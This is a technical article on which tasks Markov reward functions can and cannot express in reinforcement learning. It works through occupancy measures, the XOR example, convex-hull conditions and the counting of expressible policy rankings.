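# What Markov Reward Functions Can and Cannot Express

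## Tasks, rewards and what it means to express one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action. A designer who wants a robot to cross a room, or a program to win at chess, has to turn that goal into a rule for assigning these numbers. The rule nearly always depends only on where the agent was at the latest step, what it did and where it ended up. Such a rule is called a Markov reward function. Markov rewards are convenient because the standard algorithms are built around them, but some ordinary tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. Identifying those tasks requires a way to compute how well a given way of behaving scores under a given reward function, and a definition of "task" that does not mention reward.

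### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a start state s₀, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment is everything in the model except the reward function.

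*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as a function R(s, a) of state and action, while other authors let it depend on the next state as well. The difference doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because averaging the reward over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. But a reward that depends on anything before the current state is history-dependent and therefore not Markov.

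A stationary policy is a rule that picks an action based only on the current state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one picks at random with fixed probabilities. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ so that early rewards count for more and the infinite sum stays finite. The return can vary between runs because of chance, so the start-state value of a policy, V(π), is its expected return for runs that begin in s₀. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

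A two-state example illustrates all of this. The states are s₀ and s₁, the actions are a₁ and a₂, and either action moves the agent to the other state. Let γ be 1/2, and let the reward be 3 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in both states. There are four deterministic policies. Write π₁₂ for the one that takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and name the others similarly. Starting from s₀, π₁₂ gives rewards 3, 0, 3, 0, …, so its discounted return is 3 + 3/4 + 3/16 + … = 4. Policy π₂₁ gives rewards 0, 3, 0, 3, …, for a return of 2. Policy π₁₁ gives a reward of 3 at every step, for a return of 6, and π₂₂ has a return of 0.

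### Counting visits instead of rewards

There is a second route to the same numbers, which counts the visits first and brings in the rewards only at the end. The occupancy measure of a policy is a vector with one entry for each state-action pair, and the entry is the expected number of times the agent is in that state and takes that action, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

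In the example, the agent is in s₀ at steps 0, 2, 4, …, which gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 discounted visits. It is in s₁ at the odd steps, which gives 2/3.

| | (s₀, a₁) | (s₀, a₂) | (s₁, a₁) | (s₁, a₂) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | |
| Occupancy of π₁₁ | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 6 |
| Occupancy of π₁₂ | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Occupancy of π₂₁ | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
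| Occupancy of π₂₂ | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

Each occupancy row sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here. Chen and colleagues multiply every entry by 1 − γ so that the row becomes a probability distribution. This rescaling doesn't change any comparison between policies.

The value of a policy is the dot product of the reward row with its occupancy row. To see why, write the value as a sum over time steps. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of R(s, a) times the probability that the agent is at that pair at step t. Now regroup the double sum by pair instead of by step. Each R(s, a) multiplies the total discounted probability of its pair, and that total is ρ(s, a). Hence

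V(π) = Σ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a) = R · ρ

For π₁₂ this gives 3 × 4/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 4, as before.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe the calculation of a policy's value as two steps. The first maps the policy to its occupancy, a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, and the second applies a linear function to that point. The reward enters only in the second step, so value is linear in the occupancy. Value is generally not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because when actions affect where the agent goes, changing its behavior in one state can change how often it visits others. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how to recover the policy from the occupancy by dividing each entry by the total for its state. This fails only for states the agent never reaches, where the choice of action does not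 affect the value.

Most of the results about what Markov rewards can express depend on this linearity. In a fixed environment, "π is better than π′" means R · (ρ − ρ′) > 0, which is one linear inequality in the unknown entries of R. A suitable reward exists if and only if the task's inequalities have a common solution. Sometimes the occupancies alone show that there is none. In the table, the rows for π₁₁ and π₂₂ add up to the same vector as the rows for π₁₂ and π₂₁, so the two pairs of policies have the same total value under every possible reward (6 + 0 = 4 + 2 in the case above). The standard example of an inexpressible task is XOR, which requires choosing different actions in the two states. No reward can express it because π₁₂ and π₂₁ would both need higher values than π₁₁ and π₂₂, which would make the totals unequal.

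### Alice and Bob

Interest in the question grew out of the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this claim through a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who will maximize whatever reward he gets. She cannot explain the task to him and can only choose the reward function. The question is whether there is always a reward function that conveys what she wants.

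Abel and colleagues use two characters, Alice and Bob, to separate two questions that practitioners often conflate: what a task is, and what signal can convey it. They treat reward as an answer to the second question only. Alice already has the task in mind in some other form, and she translates it into reward. If the task were defined as the reward function, reward could express every task and there would be nothing to investigate. Alice may know every detail of the environment, whereas Bob has to learn about it from experience.

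Abel and Ho (2026) extend the comparison with language in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and acquires meaning through the preferences over policies that it helps to induce. The small example supports this: adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 2, and doubling the rewards doubles every value, but neither change alters the ranking of the four policies.

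*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) objects that defining goals in terms of behavior reduces the role of computation in intelligence. If the goal already specifies the policy, the agent only has to carry it out. The paper starts instead from preferences over histories of observations and actions, stated without reference to any environment. The objection has some force as a point about intelligence, but it matters less for the narrower question of what a reward can convey. This is because Alice can know which policies are good without Bob knowing them, and testing whether a reward conveys her goal to him requires knowing what that goal is.

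### Three kinds of task

Alice's task might begin as a phrase such as "balance this pole", or as a picture of any winning position in chess. Both examples come from the summary that Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) wrote for DeepMind's website under the same title as their paper. But proving anything about tasks requires a form that values and returns can either satisfy or violate, and the paper defines three such forms.

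A *set of acceptable policies* (SOAP) is a non-empty set of deterministic policies that Alice counts as good, with all others counted as bad. Expressing a SOAP can mean two things. In the strict sense, which Abel and colleagues call "equal" and treat as standard, all the good policies must be optimal, with the same start-state value, and every bad policy must have a lower value. In the looser "range" sense, the good policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher start-state value than every bad one.

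The two readings give different answers even in the two-state example. Suppose Alice will accept anything except always taking a₂. The reward in the table expresses this task on the range reading, since 6, 4 and 2 all exceed 0. No reward expresses it on the equal reading, because if π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ share one value, the equality of sums forces π₂₂ to have that value too. It is therefore worth checking which reading an author uses. Abel and Ho, looking back at the 2021 results, state only the looser condition.

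A *policy ordering* is a full or partial ranking of the deterministic policies. For each pair, Alice can say that one policy is better, say that the two are equally good, or leave them unranked. A reward expresses the ordering if the policies' start-state values satisfy every comparison she makes; the values of unranked pairs can be in any order. On the equal reading, a set of acceptable policies is a special case of a policy ordering, in which the good policies are tied and rank above the bad ones.

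A *trajectory ordering* ranks sequences of N state-action pairs that begin in the start state. The ranking may again be partial. The reward must give the sequences discounted N-step returns that match these comparisons. The returns don't depend on probabilities, because each sequence is fixed. With N = 2 and the rewards above, taking a₁ and then a₂ returns 3, while taking a₂ and then a₁ returns 1.5. The return is also linear in the reward, but its coefficients are discounted counts of the state-action pairs in the sequence instead of expected visits. Alice can use such an ordering to state preferences about how a goal is reached. For example, she can say that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is good, and so is reaching some halfway point within twenty.

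### One good policy is easy

One reason not to define a task as a single best policy is that the problem then becomes nearly trivial. Given any deterministic stationary policy, Skalse and Abate construct a reward that makes it optimal. It gives 0 for the action the policy would choose in each state and −1 for any other. The chosen policy then has value 0, and any policy that departs from it in a state the agent reaches has a negative value. (If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, no reward can separate their start-state values.) The restriction to deterministic policies matters because every finite decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, so a policy that has to randomize can at best tie with a deterministic one.

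Reproducing a ranking is much harder. Suppose Alice's favorite policy in the two-state example is π₂₁. The construction gives it the value 0, followed by π₂₂ at −2/3, π₁₁ at −4/3 and π₁₂ at −2. A heavier penalty for a₂ in s₁ would move π₁₁ into second place, but no reward can put π₁₂ there while π₂₁ stays first. The values of π₁₂ and π₂₁ must have the same sum as those of π₁₁ and π₂₂, so if π₂₁ lies above both π₁₁ and π₂₂, then π₁₂ must lie below both.

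The ranking of policies below the best one matters because Bob, though he tries to maximize reward, often will not find the best policy. Skalse and Abate point out that in a robotics problem, for example, finding the best policy is typically out of reach, so what the designer gets depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that training might produce. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare policy orderings for the same reason in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Abel and colleagues add a textbook example, a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behavior, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays in the start cell forever, and most designers would care about the difference.

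### What the basic results assume

Abel and colleagues prove their results under a set of simplifying assumptions, and whether a task counts as inexpressible can depend on them.

- The environment is finite. Alice also knows it completely, transition probabilities included.
- Rewards are Markov and deterministic, so the same transition always pays the same amount. The authors defend the Markov restriction partly on the ground that a reward defined over whole histories is a hard thing to learn from, since the number of possible histories explodes with their length.
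- The policies under comparison are deterministic. That keeps their number finite: four in the two-state example, and 81 with four states and three actions. Skalse and Abate and Subramani and colleagues require a reward to rank the stochastic policies correctly too, which is a stronger demand.
- The discount factor is fixed and belongs to the environment. Subramani and colleagues count it as part of the objective instead. Their designer therefore has one more thing to choose, and a proof that she cannot express some task has to cover every discount factor at once.
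- Policies compete on their value at the start state alone. This is less restrictive than it sounds. To cover a random start, one adds an extra state from which every action leads to the desired distribution. One could also demand that good policies beat bad ones from every state, but many inexpressible tasks, XOR among them, stay inexpressible under that criterion.
- Learning speed does not count. Rewards do two jobs in practice: they define the task, and they leave a trail of crumbs that helps the agent find a solution. Only the first job is at issue here. A reward that pays out once, at the far end of a long maze, may express its task perfectly and still be close to useless for training.

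## Which sets of acceptable policies a reward can single out

The XOR task, in which Alice accepts only π₁₂ and π₂₁, is named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The occupancy table showed that no Markov reward can single out these two policies when the discount factor is 1/2, and the same reasoning works for every discount factor.

Whatever the agent does, it pays N₀ = 1/(1 − γ²) discounted visits to s₀ and N₁ = γ/(1 − γ²) to s₁. The policy that takes aᵢ in s₀ and aⱼ in s₁ therefore has the value

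Vᵢⱼ = N₀ · R(s₀, aᵢ) + N₁ · R(s₁, aⱼ)

Write out V₁₂ + V₂₁ and each of the four possible terms appears once. The same four terms appear in V₁₁ + V₂₂. Hence

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

for every reward, and π₁₂ and π₂₁ cannot both beat π₁₁ and π₂₂. So XOR fails on the range reading, and also on the equal reading, which demands more. Trying to force the equal reading makes matters worse. If Alice gives π₁₂ and π₂₁ the same optimal value v, then V₁₁ and V₂₂ add up to 2v while neither can exceed v. All four policies tie, and the reward conveys nothing.

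Alice wants a₁ in s₁ to earn a high reward if Bob took a₂ in s₀ and a low one if he took a₁ there, but a Markov reward function assigns it one fixed number. Bowling and colleagues call this an "entailment" failure and trace it to one of their axioms, under which an earlier step can weaken a preference between two continuations but never reverse it. Alice's preference does reverse, because she wants Bob to take in s₁ whichever action he did not take in s₀.

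### Policies that differ only where the agent never goes

Abel and colleagues also describe a failure that doesn't involve combining actions. In a different two-state environment, π₂₁ and π₂₂ both stay in s₀ forever, and Alice accepts only π₂₁. The two policies differ only in s₁, which neither visits, so they have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same value under every Markov reward.

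It is debatable whether this should count against Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues assume that a preference between two policies must come from a difference in the histories they produce, and on that assumption Alice's request isn't a coherent preference. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, excludes such cases by considering only *consistent* tasks, in which no good policy has the same occupancy as a bad one. If Alice does care what Bob would do in s₁, she can start some of his runs there, and a reward can then separate the two policies. This remedy doesn't help with XOR, because every policy there already visits both states and all four occupancies differ.

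### Changing one state at a time

A more general argument shows that no choice of environment makes the XOR task expressible. It is needed because the earlier proof relied on visits that don't depend on the agent's actions. If actions affected where the agent goes, the two sums would generally differ.

The argument starts from policy improvement, a standard fact. Suppose an agent follows π, and in some state s it would do better by taking another action once and then returning to π. Then the policy that always takes that other action in s, and otherwise agrees with π, has a higher value from s and at least as high a value from every other state. If no state has such a switch, π is optimal from every state. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a series of these switches leads from any policy to an optimal one.

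If a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, on either reading, that set must be connected, meaning that one can get from any good policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time without passing through a bad policy. Improving a good policy one state at a time never lowers its start-state value, so every policy on the way to an optimal one still beats all the bad policies and must itself be good. Two good policies may lead to different optimal policies, but swapping actions one state at a time turns one optimum into the other. Every policy in between is also optimal, because it uses only actions that are optimal in their states. Abel and colleagues use this argument to shorten the linear program that tests whether a set is expressible.

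XOR is not connected. The policies π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states, and changing either one in a single state gives π₁₁ or π₂₂, which are both bad. This argument does not depend on the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so no choice of them makes the task expressible. Abel and colleagues' Proposition 4.2 is that some tasks stay inexpressible even if Alice may choose either the transition probabilities or the discount factor along with the reward. In their proof, they state this for XOR without working through the cases. Connectivity explains why it holds, and also covers the case where she chooses all three.

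Abel and colleagues give a more natural example than XOR of a task with the same defect. In a grid world, where each state is a cell, Alice tells Bob to "always move the same direction". She accepts four policies: always left, always up, always right and always down. Any two of these differ in every cell, so in a three-by-three grid they are nine single-state changes apart, and every policy in between breaks the instruction. A person could easily follow the instruction, but no Markov reward on the grid's cells can convey it, because whether "left" is acceptable in one cell depends on what Bob does in the others.

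Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that, for each of the three kinds of task (sets of acceptable policies, policy orderings and trajectory orderings), some task in some environment cannot be realized by any Markov reward. In some environments, though, Markov rewards can express every set of acceptable policies. If there is only one state, each deterministic policy is just one action, so Alice can express any set, on both readings, by giving a reward of 1 for the actions she accepts and 0 for the rest. Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the theorem, that every finite environment has some inexpressible set of acceptable policies, is therefore too strong.

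The restatement needs only a small correction, though. If the agent has at least two actions to choose from in at least two states, then accepting only two policies that differ in exactly two of those states gives a set that is not connected, so no reward expresses it. This confirms a remark by Abel and colleagues that such examples "likely exist" whenever there is more than one state and more than one action.

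Connectivity is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose Bob visits three states in a fixed cycle, with two actions in each, and Alice accepts only π₁₁₁, π₁₁₂, π₁₂₂ and π₂₂₂. Once Bob has switched to a₂, he must not go back to a₁ before the cycle ends. Each policy in the list differs from the next in one state, so the set is connected. But π₁₁₁ and π₂₂₂ together use each action once in each state, and so do the bad policies π₁₂₁ and π₂₁₂. The two pairs therefore have the same total value under every reward, so, as in XOR, no reward can make both acceptable policies better than both bad ones.

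When stochastic policies are included, however, the policies whose value reaches a threshold form a connected set for any reward and any threshold, meaning that a continuous path within the set joins any two of them. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) proved this in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* for long-run average reward, assuming that every policy keeps returning to every state, and noted that it extends to discounted reward. Their path mixes the two policies' action probabilities, weighted by how often each policy visits the state. The occupancy therefore moves in a straight line, so the value never drops below the lower of the two endpoints' values.

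In the XOR environment, this path leads from π₁₂ to π₂₁ through policies that take a₁ with probability p in s₀ and 1 − p in s₁. It never passes through π₁₁ or π₂₂, so the continuous version of connectivity does not by itself rule out XOR. But it does mean that any reward that favors both π₁₂ and π₂₁ also favors the policy halfway between them, which chooses each action with probability 1/2 in each state and so often takes the same action twice.

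### Equal expression: a menu of actions for each state

On the equal reading, where all the good policies must be optimal, Skalse and Abate give an exact answer in an appendix. A set of policies, stochastic ones included, is the set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if each state can be assigned a non-empty set of allowed actions so that the policies in the set are exactly those that always choose allowed actions.

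In one direction of the proof, the menus are given. A reward of 0 for every allowed action and −1 for any other makes exactly the policies that follow the menus optimal, as in the case of a single chosen policy. In the other direction, the reward is given. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, and let each state's menu contain the actions with the highest Q*. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only these actions.

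If two policies are optimal, so is any policy that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest, because the agent can choose among the optimal actions in each state independently. Suppose a reward makes "always left", "always up", "always right" and "always down" all optimal from every cell of a three-by-three grid. Then all four actions are optimal in every cell, so all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies are optimal.

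This can also be seen geometrically. With two states and two actions, a policy is a point in a square, with the probabilities of taking a₁ in s₀ and in s₁ as its coordinates. The deterministic policies are the corners. Choosing a menu for each state gives a corner, a side or the whole square, and these are the square's faces. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, proved that when every policy visits every state, the set of possible occupancies has the same arrangement of faces as the set of policies. (Their theorem also covers agents that see only part of the state.) Value is linear in the occupancy, and the points where a linear function is largest on a flat-sided shape form a face. The two XOR policies are at opposite corners, and the only face containing both is the whole square, so in this case any reward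 that makes both optimal makes every policy optimal.

With four states and three actions, there are seven non-empty menus per state, so 7⁴ = 2,401 sets of policies are expressible if every policy visits every state. The 81 deterministic policies have about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty subsets, but most of these are arbitrary collections that no designer would want, so comparing the two totals exaggerates the problem. A fairer comparison is to count only tasks with two good policies. There are 3,240 such pairs, and Alice can express the 324 in which the policies differ in a single state, or one in ten.

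Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one that maximizes expected value over the distribution of start states. Under that definition, the menu rule is exact only if every policy reaches every state. Otherwise, an optimal policy has to choose from the menu in the states it reaches but can take any action elsewhere.

For example, let a₂ keep the agent in s₀, and let a₁ send it to s₁, where it stays whatever it does. The reward is 1 at every step, except for taking a₂ in s₁, which gives 0. With γ = 1/2, the policies π₁₁, π₂₁ and π₂₂ all have a start-state value of 2, and π₁₂ has a value of 1. The first three are therefore the optimal policies, but their actions cannot be freely combined. Taking the action of π₁₁ in s₀ and that of π₂₂ in s₁ gives π₁₂, which is not optimal. Policy π₂₂ is optimal despite choosing a suboptimal action in s₁ only because it never reaches s₁.

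A reward determines a menu of optimal actions in each state, and any policy that chooses only from these menus is optimal, so a reward cannot require randomness. Skalse and Abate's example is "play rock, paper, and scissors with equal probability". With one state and three actions, a policy's value is the average of the three rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities and divided by 1 − γ. That average equals the largest reward only if every action with positive probability has that reward. If playing all three equally is optimal, then all three have the same reward, and always playing rock is optimal too.

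This also holds with more than one state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the optimal policies are exactly the mixtures of the deterministic optimal ones. People randomize in the actual game because an opponent might notice a pattern and exploit it, but an environment with one state and fixed rewards has no such opponent.

### Range expression: one threshold or several

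The range reading is less strict. Abel and colleagues define it with a tolerance ε ≥ 0. Every good policy must have a start-state value within ε of the optimum, and every bad policy must have one more than ε below the optimum. Setting ε to 0 gives the equal reading, so any set expressible on the equal reading is also expressible on the range reading.

Their Proposition 3.1 says that the converse fails, and the proof is the earlier task of accepting everything except π₂₂. The four policies in that environment have 15 non-empty subsets in all, and every set of three behaves the same way:

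| Good policies | Number of sets | Equal | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | yes | yes |
| Two that differ in one state | 4 | yes | yes |
| Two that differ in both states | 2 | no | no |
| Three policies | 4 | no | yes |
| All four | 1 | yes | yes |

Alice can express nine of the sets under the equal reading and 13 under the range reading. The two sets she cannot express under either reading are XOR and its mirror image, "take the same action in both states".

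For larger environments, Miura gives a necessary and sufficient condition. Because Alice's lists are finite, the range reading amounts to finding a reward and a threshold c such that every good policy has a value of at least c and every bad policy has less. Each policy's occupancy can be plotted as a point. The convex hull of a group of points is the set of all their weighted averages. A suitable reward and threshold exist if and only if the hull of the good points and the hull of the bad points do not meet.

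This is because the points with R · ρ = c form a hyperplane, so choosing a reward and a threshold is the same as choosing a hyperplane. A hyperplane can separate two finite sets of points exactly when their convex hulls don't intersect. In XOR the hulls intersect because the midpoint between π₁₂ and π₂₁ is also the midpoint between π₁₁ and π₂₂. The three-state cycle fails for the same reason.

Miura then allows Alice to use several rewards, each with its own threshold, and to count a policy as acceptable if it meets all of them. This uses the constraints from constrained decision processes without the maximizing. The condition becomes much weaker, requiring only that no bad policy's point lie inside the hull of the good points. The bad points can now surround the good ones, since Alice can exclude each bad point with a separate reward and threshold.

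The weaker condition holds for deterministic policies whenever the task is consistent. This result depends on a fact from *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*.

A lemma in that 2024 paper establishes that the occupancies of deterministic policies are exactly the corners of the set of all possible occupancies. A corner is never a weighted average of other points in the set, so a bad deterministic policy's occupancy cannot lie inside the hull of the good ones, and a single cut can separate it from them. Each cut is one reward with one threshold, and one cut for each bad policy is always enough.

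XOR needs only two rewards. Miura's solution uses γ = 0.9. The first reward is 1 for a₂ and 0 for a₁, with a threshold of 2, and the second is −1 for a₂ and 0 for a₁, with a threshold of −8. Together they require the discounted number of times the agent takes a₂ to be between 2 and 8. That number is 0 for π₁₁, about 4.7 for π₁₂, about 5.3 for π₂₁ and 10 for π₂₂, so only the two acceptable policies, π₁₂ and π₂₁, meet both thresholds.

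The general guarantee uses one reward per bad policy, which would mean 262,140 rewards for "always move in the same direction" in a three-by-three grid. Fewer may suffice, but Miura gives no algorithm for finding the smallest number.

The guarantee also depends on excluding stochastic policies. The policy that picks its action by a fair coin toss in each state takes a₂ for 5 discounted steps out of 10, so it passes both of Miura's thresholds, even though it takes the same action in both states half the time. If Alice counts that policy as bad, no number of rewards with thresholds can express her task, because the policy's occupancy lies exactly halfway between those of π₁₂ and π₂₁.

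## Which orderings of policies and trajectories a reward can reproduce

To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward only has to separate good policies from bad ones. A policy ordering can also rank the policies within each group. This extra detail can make the ordering impossible to express, even when every good-bad split it implies can be expressed by some reward. Plotting the policies' occupancy measures shows why.

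### Policies as points, a reward as a direction

In the alternating two-state example with γ = 1/2, the total visits to each state are fixed, so the two occupancy entries for a₁ determine the other two. Using these two entries as coordinates puts policy π₂₂ at (0, 0), π₁₂ at (4/3, 0), π₂₁ at (0, 2/3) and π₁₁ at (4/3, 2/3). These points are the corners of a rectangle, and the stochastic policies fill the rest of it. For larger environments, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of dimensions needed as |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

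Each reward corresponds to a vector in this plane. The horizontal component is how much more a₁ earns than a₂ in s₀, and the vertical component is the same difference in s₁. A policy's value is the dot product of its point with this vector, plus a constant that is the same for every policy, so policies rank higher the farther their points lie in the vector's direction. For example, a reward of 3 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in both states gives the vector (3, 3), and the values of π₂₂, π₂₁, π₁₂ and π₁₁ are 0, 2, 4 and 6.

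Lengthening the arrow doesn't change the ranking of policies, but turning it can. The ranking stays the same until the arrow is perpendicular to a line joining two policies. Those two policies tie at that angle and swap places when the arrow turns past it.

### A test for a list of comparisons

Suppose Alice lists k strict comparisons. For the i-th one, let dᵢ be the occupancy of the better policy minus that of the worse one. She needs a reward R with R · dᵢ > 0 for every i. Gordan's theorem, one of the "theorems of the alternative" used in linear programming, states that exactly one of the following is true:

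- such an R exists;
- there are weights λ₁, …, λₖ, all at least 0 and not all 0, for which λ₁d₁ + … + λₖdₖ = 0.

Both cannot be true. If they were, taking the dot product of R with the weighted sum would give 0, but every term with a positive weight would be positive. To see that one must be true, suppose no such weights exist. Then the convex hull of the differences does not contain the origin. Let R be the point in the hull nearest the origin. Every point d in the hull satisfies R · d ≥ R · R > 0, because otherwise moving from R toward d would lead closer to the origin. So R is a reward that works.

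If Alice also ranks some policies as equal, the differences for those pairs may have weights of either sign, but at least one strict comparison must still have a positive weight. The test also detects inconsistent lists. For example, if she ranks π above π′, π′ above π″ and π″ above π, the three differences add up to zero.

In XOR, two comparisons are enough to cause the failure. Alice wants π₁₂ above π₁₁ and π₂₁ above π₂₂. With the entries in the order (s₀, a₁), (s₀, a₂), (s₁, a₁), (s₁, a₂), the differences are

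π₁₂ − π₁₁: (0, 0, −2/3, 2/3)

π₂₁ − π₂₂: (0, 0, 2/3, −2/3)

and they sum to zero with weights of 1. The first comparison requires a₂ to earn more than a₁ in s₁, and the second requires the opposite. For a set of acceptable policies on the range reading, where the list compares every good policy with every bad one, the test reduces to Miura's condition on convex hulls.

### Eight rankings out of 24

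In the alternating example, Markov rewards can express 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the four policies without ties. The value of πᵢⱼ is xᵢ + yⱼ, where xᵢ is what Bob earns in s₀ and yⱼ is what he earns in s₁. A ranking without ties needs x₁ ≠ x₂ and y₁ ≠ y₂. The best policy then has the larger x and the larger y, and the worst has the smaller of each, so they differ in both states. Any of the four policies can be the best, and that choice determines the worst. The other two can come in either order, depending on whether the x's or the y's are further apart, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 rankings.

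One of these orderings is π₂₁, π₁₁, π₂₂, π₁₂, from best to worst. Alice can reproduce it with a reward of 3/2 for a₂ in s₀, 6 for a₁ in s₁ and 0 otherwise, which gives the policies values of 6, 4, 2 and 0.

No reward can produce the ranking π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₂, π₂₁, in which the best and worst policies both take a₁ in s₁. Ranking π₁₁ above π₁₂ requires y₁ > y₂, but ranking π₂₂ above π₂₁ requires y₂ > y₁.

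In the table, M stands for a policy that takes the same action in both states (π₁₁ or π₂₂), and X stands for one that takes different actions (π₁₂ or π₂₁).

| Order, best to worst | Number of rankings | Expressible |
|---|---|---|
| M X X M | 4 | yes |
| X M M X | 4 | yes |
| X X M M | 4 | no |
| M M X X | 4 | no |
| M X M X | 4 | no |
| X M X M | 4 | no |

The rankings in the third and fourth rows contain XOR or its mirror image. No reward reproduces the rankings in the last two rows either, but we could not discover this by checking sets of acceptable policies. In the ranking π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₂, π₂₁, for example, Alice could accept the top one, two or three policies. On the range reading, a reward exists for each of these sets, but no single reward puts all four policies in the right order.

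The share of rankings that a reward can express falls quickly as states are added. Suppose Bob visits three states in a fixed cycle, with two actions in each. If no policies tie, their ranking depends on which action earns more in each state (8 possibilities), how the three gaps between the actions' rewards compare in size (6), and whether the largest gap exceeds the sum of the other two (2). Rewards can therefore produce 96 of the 40,320 possible rankings of the eight policies, or one in 420. As with sets of acceptable policies, most of the rankings that rewards can't produce are arbitrary, so the ratio makes the problem look worse than it is.

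The count also depends on how actions move the agent. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine a two-state environment in which each action leads to its own state, whichever state the agent is in. The agent starts in either state with probability 1/2, and γ is again 1/2. They find that 12 of the 24 rankings are expressible. Six lines join the four points, and the ranking changes when the arrow is perpendicular to any of them, which happens twice for each distinct direction in a full turn. In a rectangle, opposite sides are parallel, so the lines have only four distinct directions and the arrow passes through eight rankings. In the environment of Skalse and colleagues, the points form a quadrilateral without parallel sides, so all six directions are distinct and there are 12 rankings.

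Let a₁ lead to s₀ and a₂ to s₁ in that environment. A reward of 3 for a₂ in s₀, 0 for a₁ in s₀ and 1 for either action in s₁ gives π₂₁, π₂₂, π₁₂ and π₁₁ the values 4, 3, 1 and 1/2. The best and worst policies now differ in only one state. Abel and colleagues suggest that a reward is unlikely to put two policies at opposite ends of a ranking if they behave almost identically. That is a reasonable guide if "almost identically" refers to occupancy. Here the occupancies are very different, because π₂₁ alternates between the states while π₁₁ settles in s₀.

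### Orderings of trajectories

The same test applies to trajectories of a fixed length N, using discounted counts of state-action pairs instead of occupancies. If Bob takes action b instead of a in state s at step t, and the states he visits stay the same, his return changes by γᵗ(R(s, b) − R(s, a)). That amount doesn't depend on what he does at other steps, so a reward cannot reproduce a preference between a and b that reverses depending on what he does at another step.

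Abel and colleagues give a two-step version of XOR as an example. In the alternating environment, Alice prefers "a₁ then a₂" and "a₂ then a₁" to "a₁ then a₁" and "a₂ then a₂", so the action she wants in s₁ depends on the one Bob took in s₀.

Doing the dishes poses a similar problem. Suppose the only state is "at the sink", the actions are washing and drying, and there are two steps. Alice prefers washing then drying to drying then washing. If washing earns w and drying earns d, this requires w + γd > d + γw, so w > d. She also prefers washing then drying to washing twice, which requires d > w, so no reward can satisfy both preferences. Recording in the state whether the plate is clean would remove the conflict, because drying a clean plate and drying a dirty one could then earn different rewards.

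Rewards can express some preferences about deadlines but not others. Suppose Bob waits k steps at the start, then goes to the goal and stays there. If the state records only his location, his N-step return has the form A + Bγᵏ for any choice of rewards, where A and B don't depend on k. As k grows, the return therefore either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. Alice can express "arriving by step 30 is better than arriving later" by giving a reward of 1 on arrival, since discounting makes earlier arrivals worth more. But she cannot make all arrivals up to step 30 equally good and later ones worse, because a tie between two arrival times forces B = 0 and makes all arrival times tie. Nor can she make step 30 the single best time to arrive.

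If the state includes a clock, a Markov reward can express all of these tasks. For the task with ties, Alice gives a reward of 1 for being at the goal when the clock reads 30. Every trajectory that arrives on time then has a return of γ³⁰, and every late one has a return of 0.

Ignoring safety, the earlier task with two deadlines requires Bob to reach the goal in fewer than thirty steps or a subgoal in fewer than twenty. Suppose that Alice's reward cannot depend on the time step and that Bob reaches each place at most once. She gives reward only on arrival, g at the goal and h at the subgoal. Reaching only the goal, at step 29, must have a higher return than reaching the subgoal at step 20 and the goal at step 30, because both arrivals in the second trajectory are too late. This requires h < γ⁹(1 − γ)g. Reaching only the subgoal, at step 19, must also have a higher return than the second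 trajectory, which requires h > γ¹¹g/(1 − γ). Both conditions can hold only if γ < 1/2. At γ = 0.9, h would have to be less than 0.04g and more than 3.1g.

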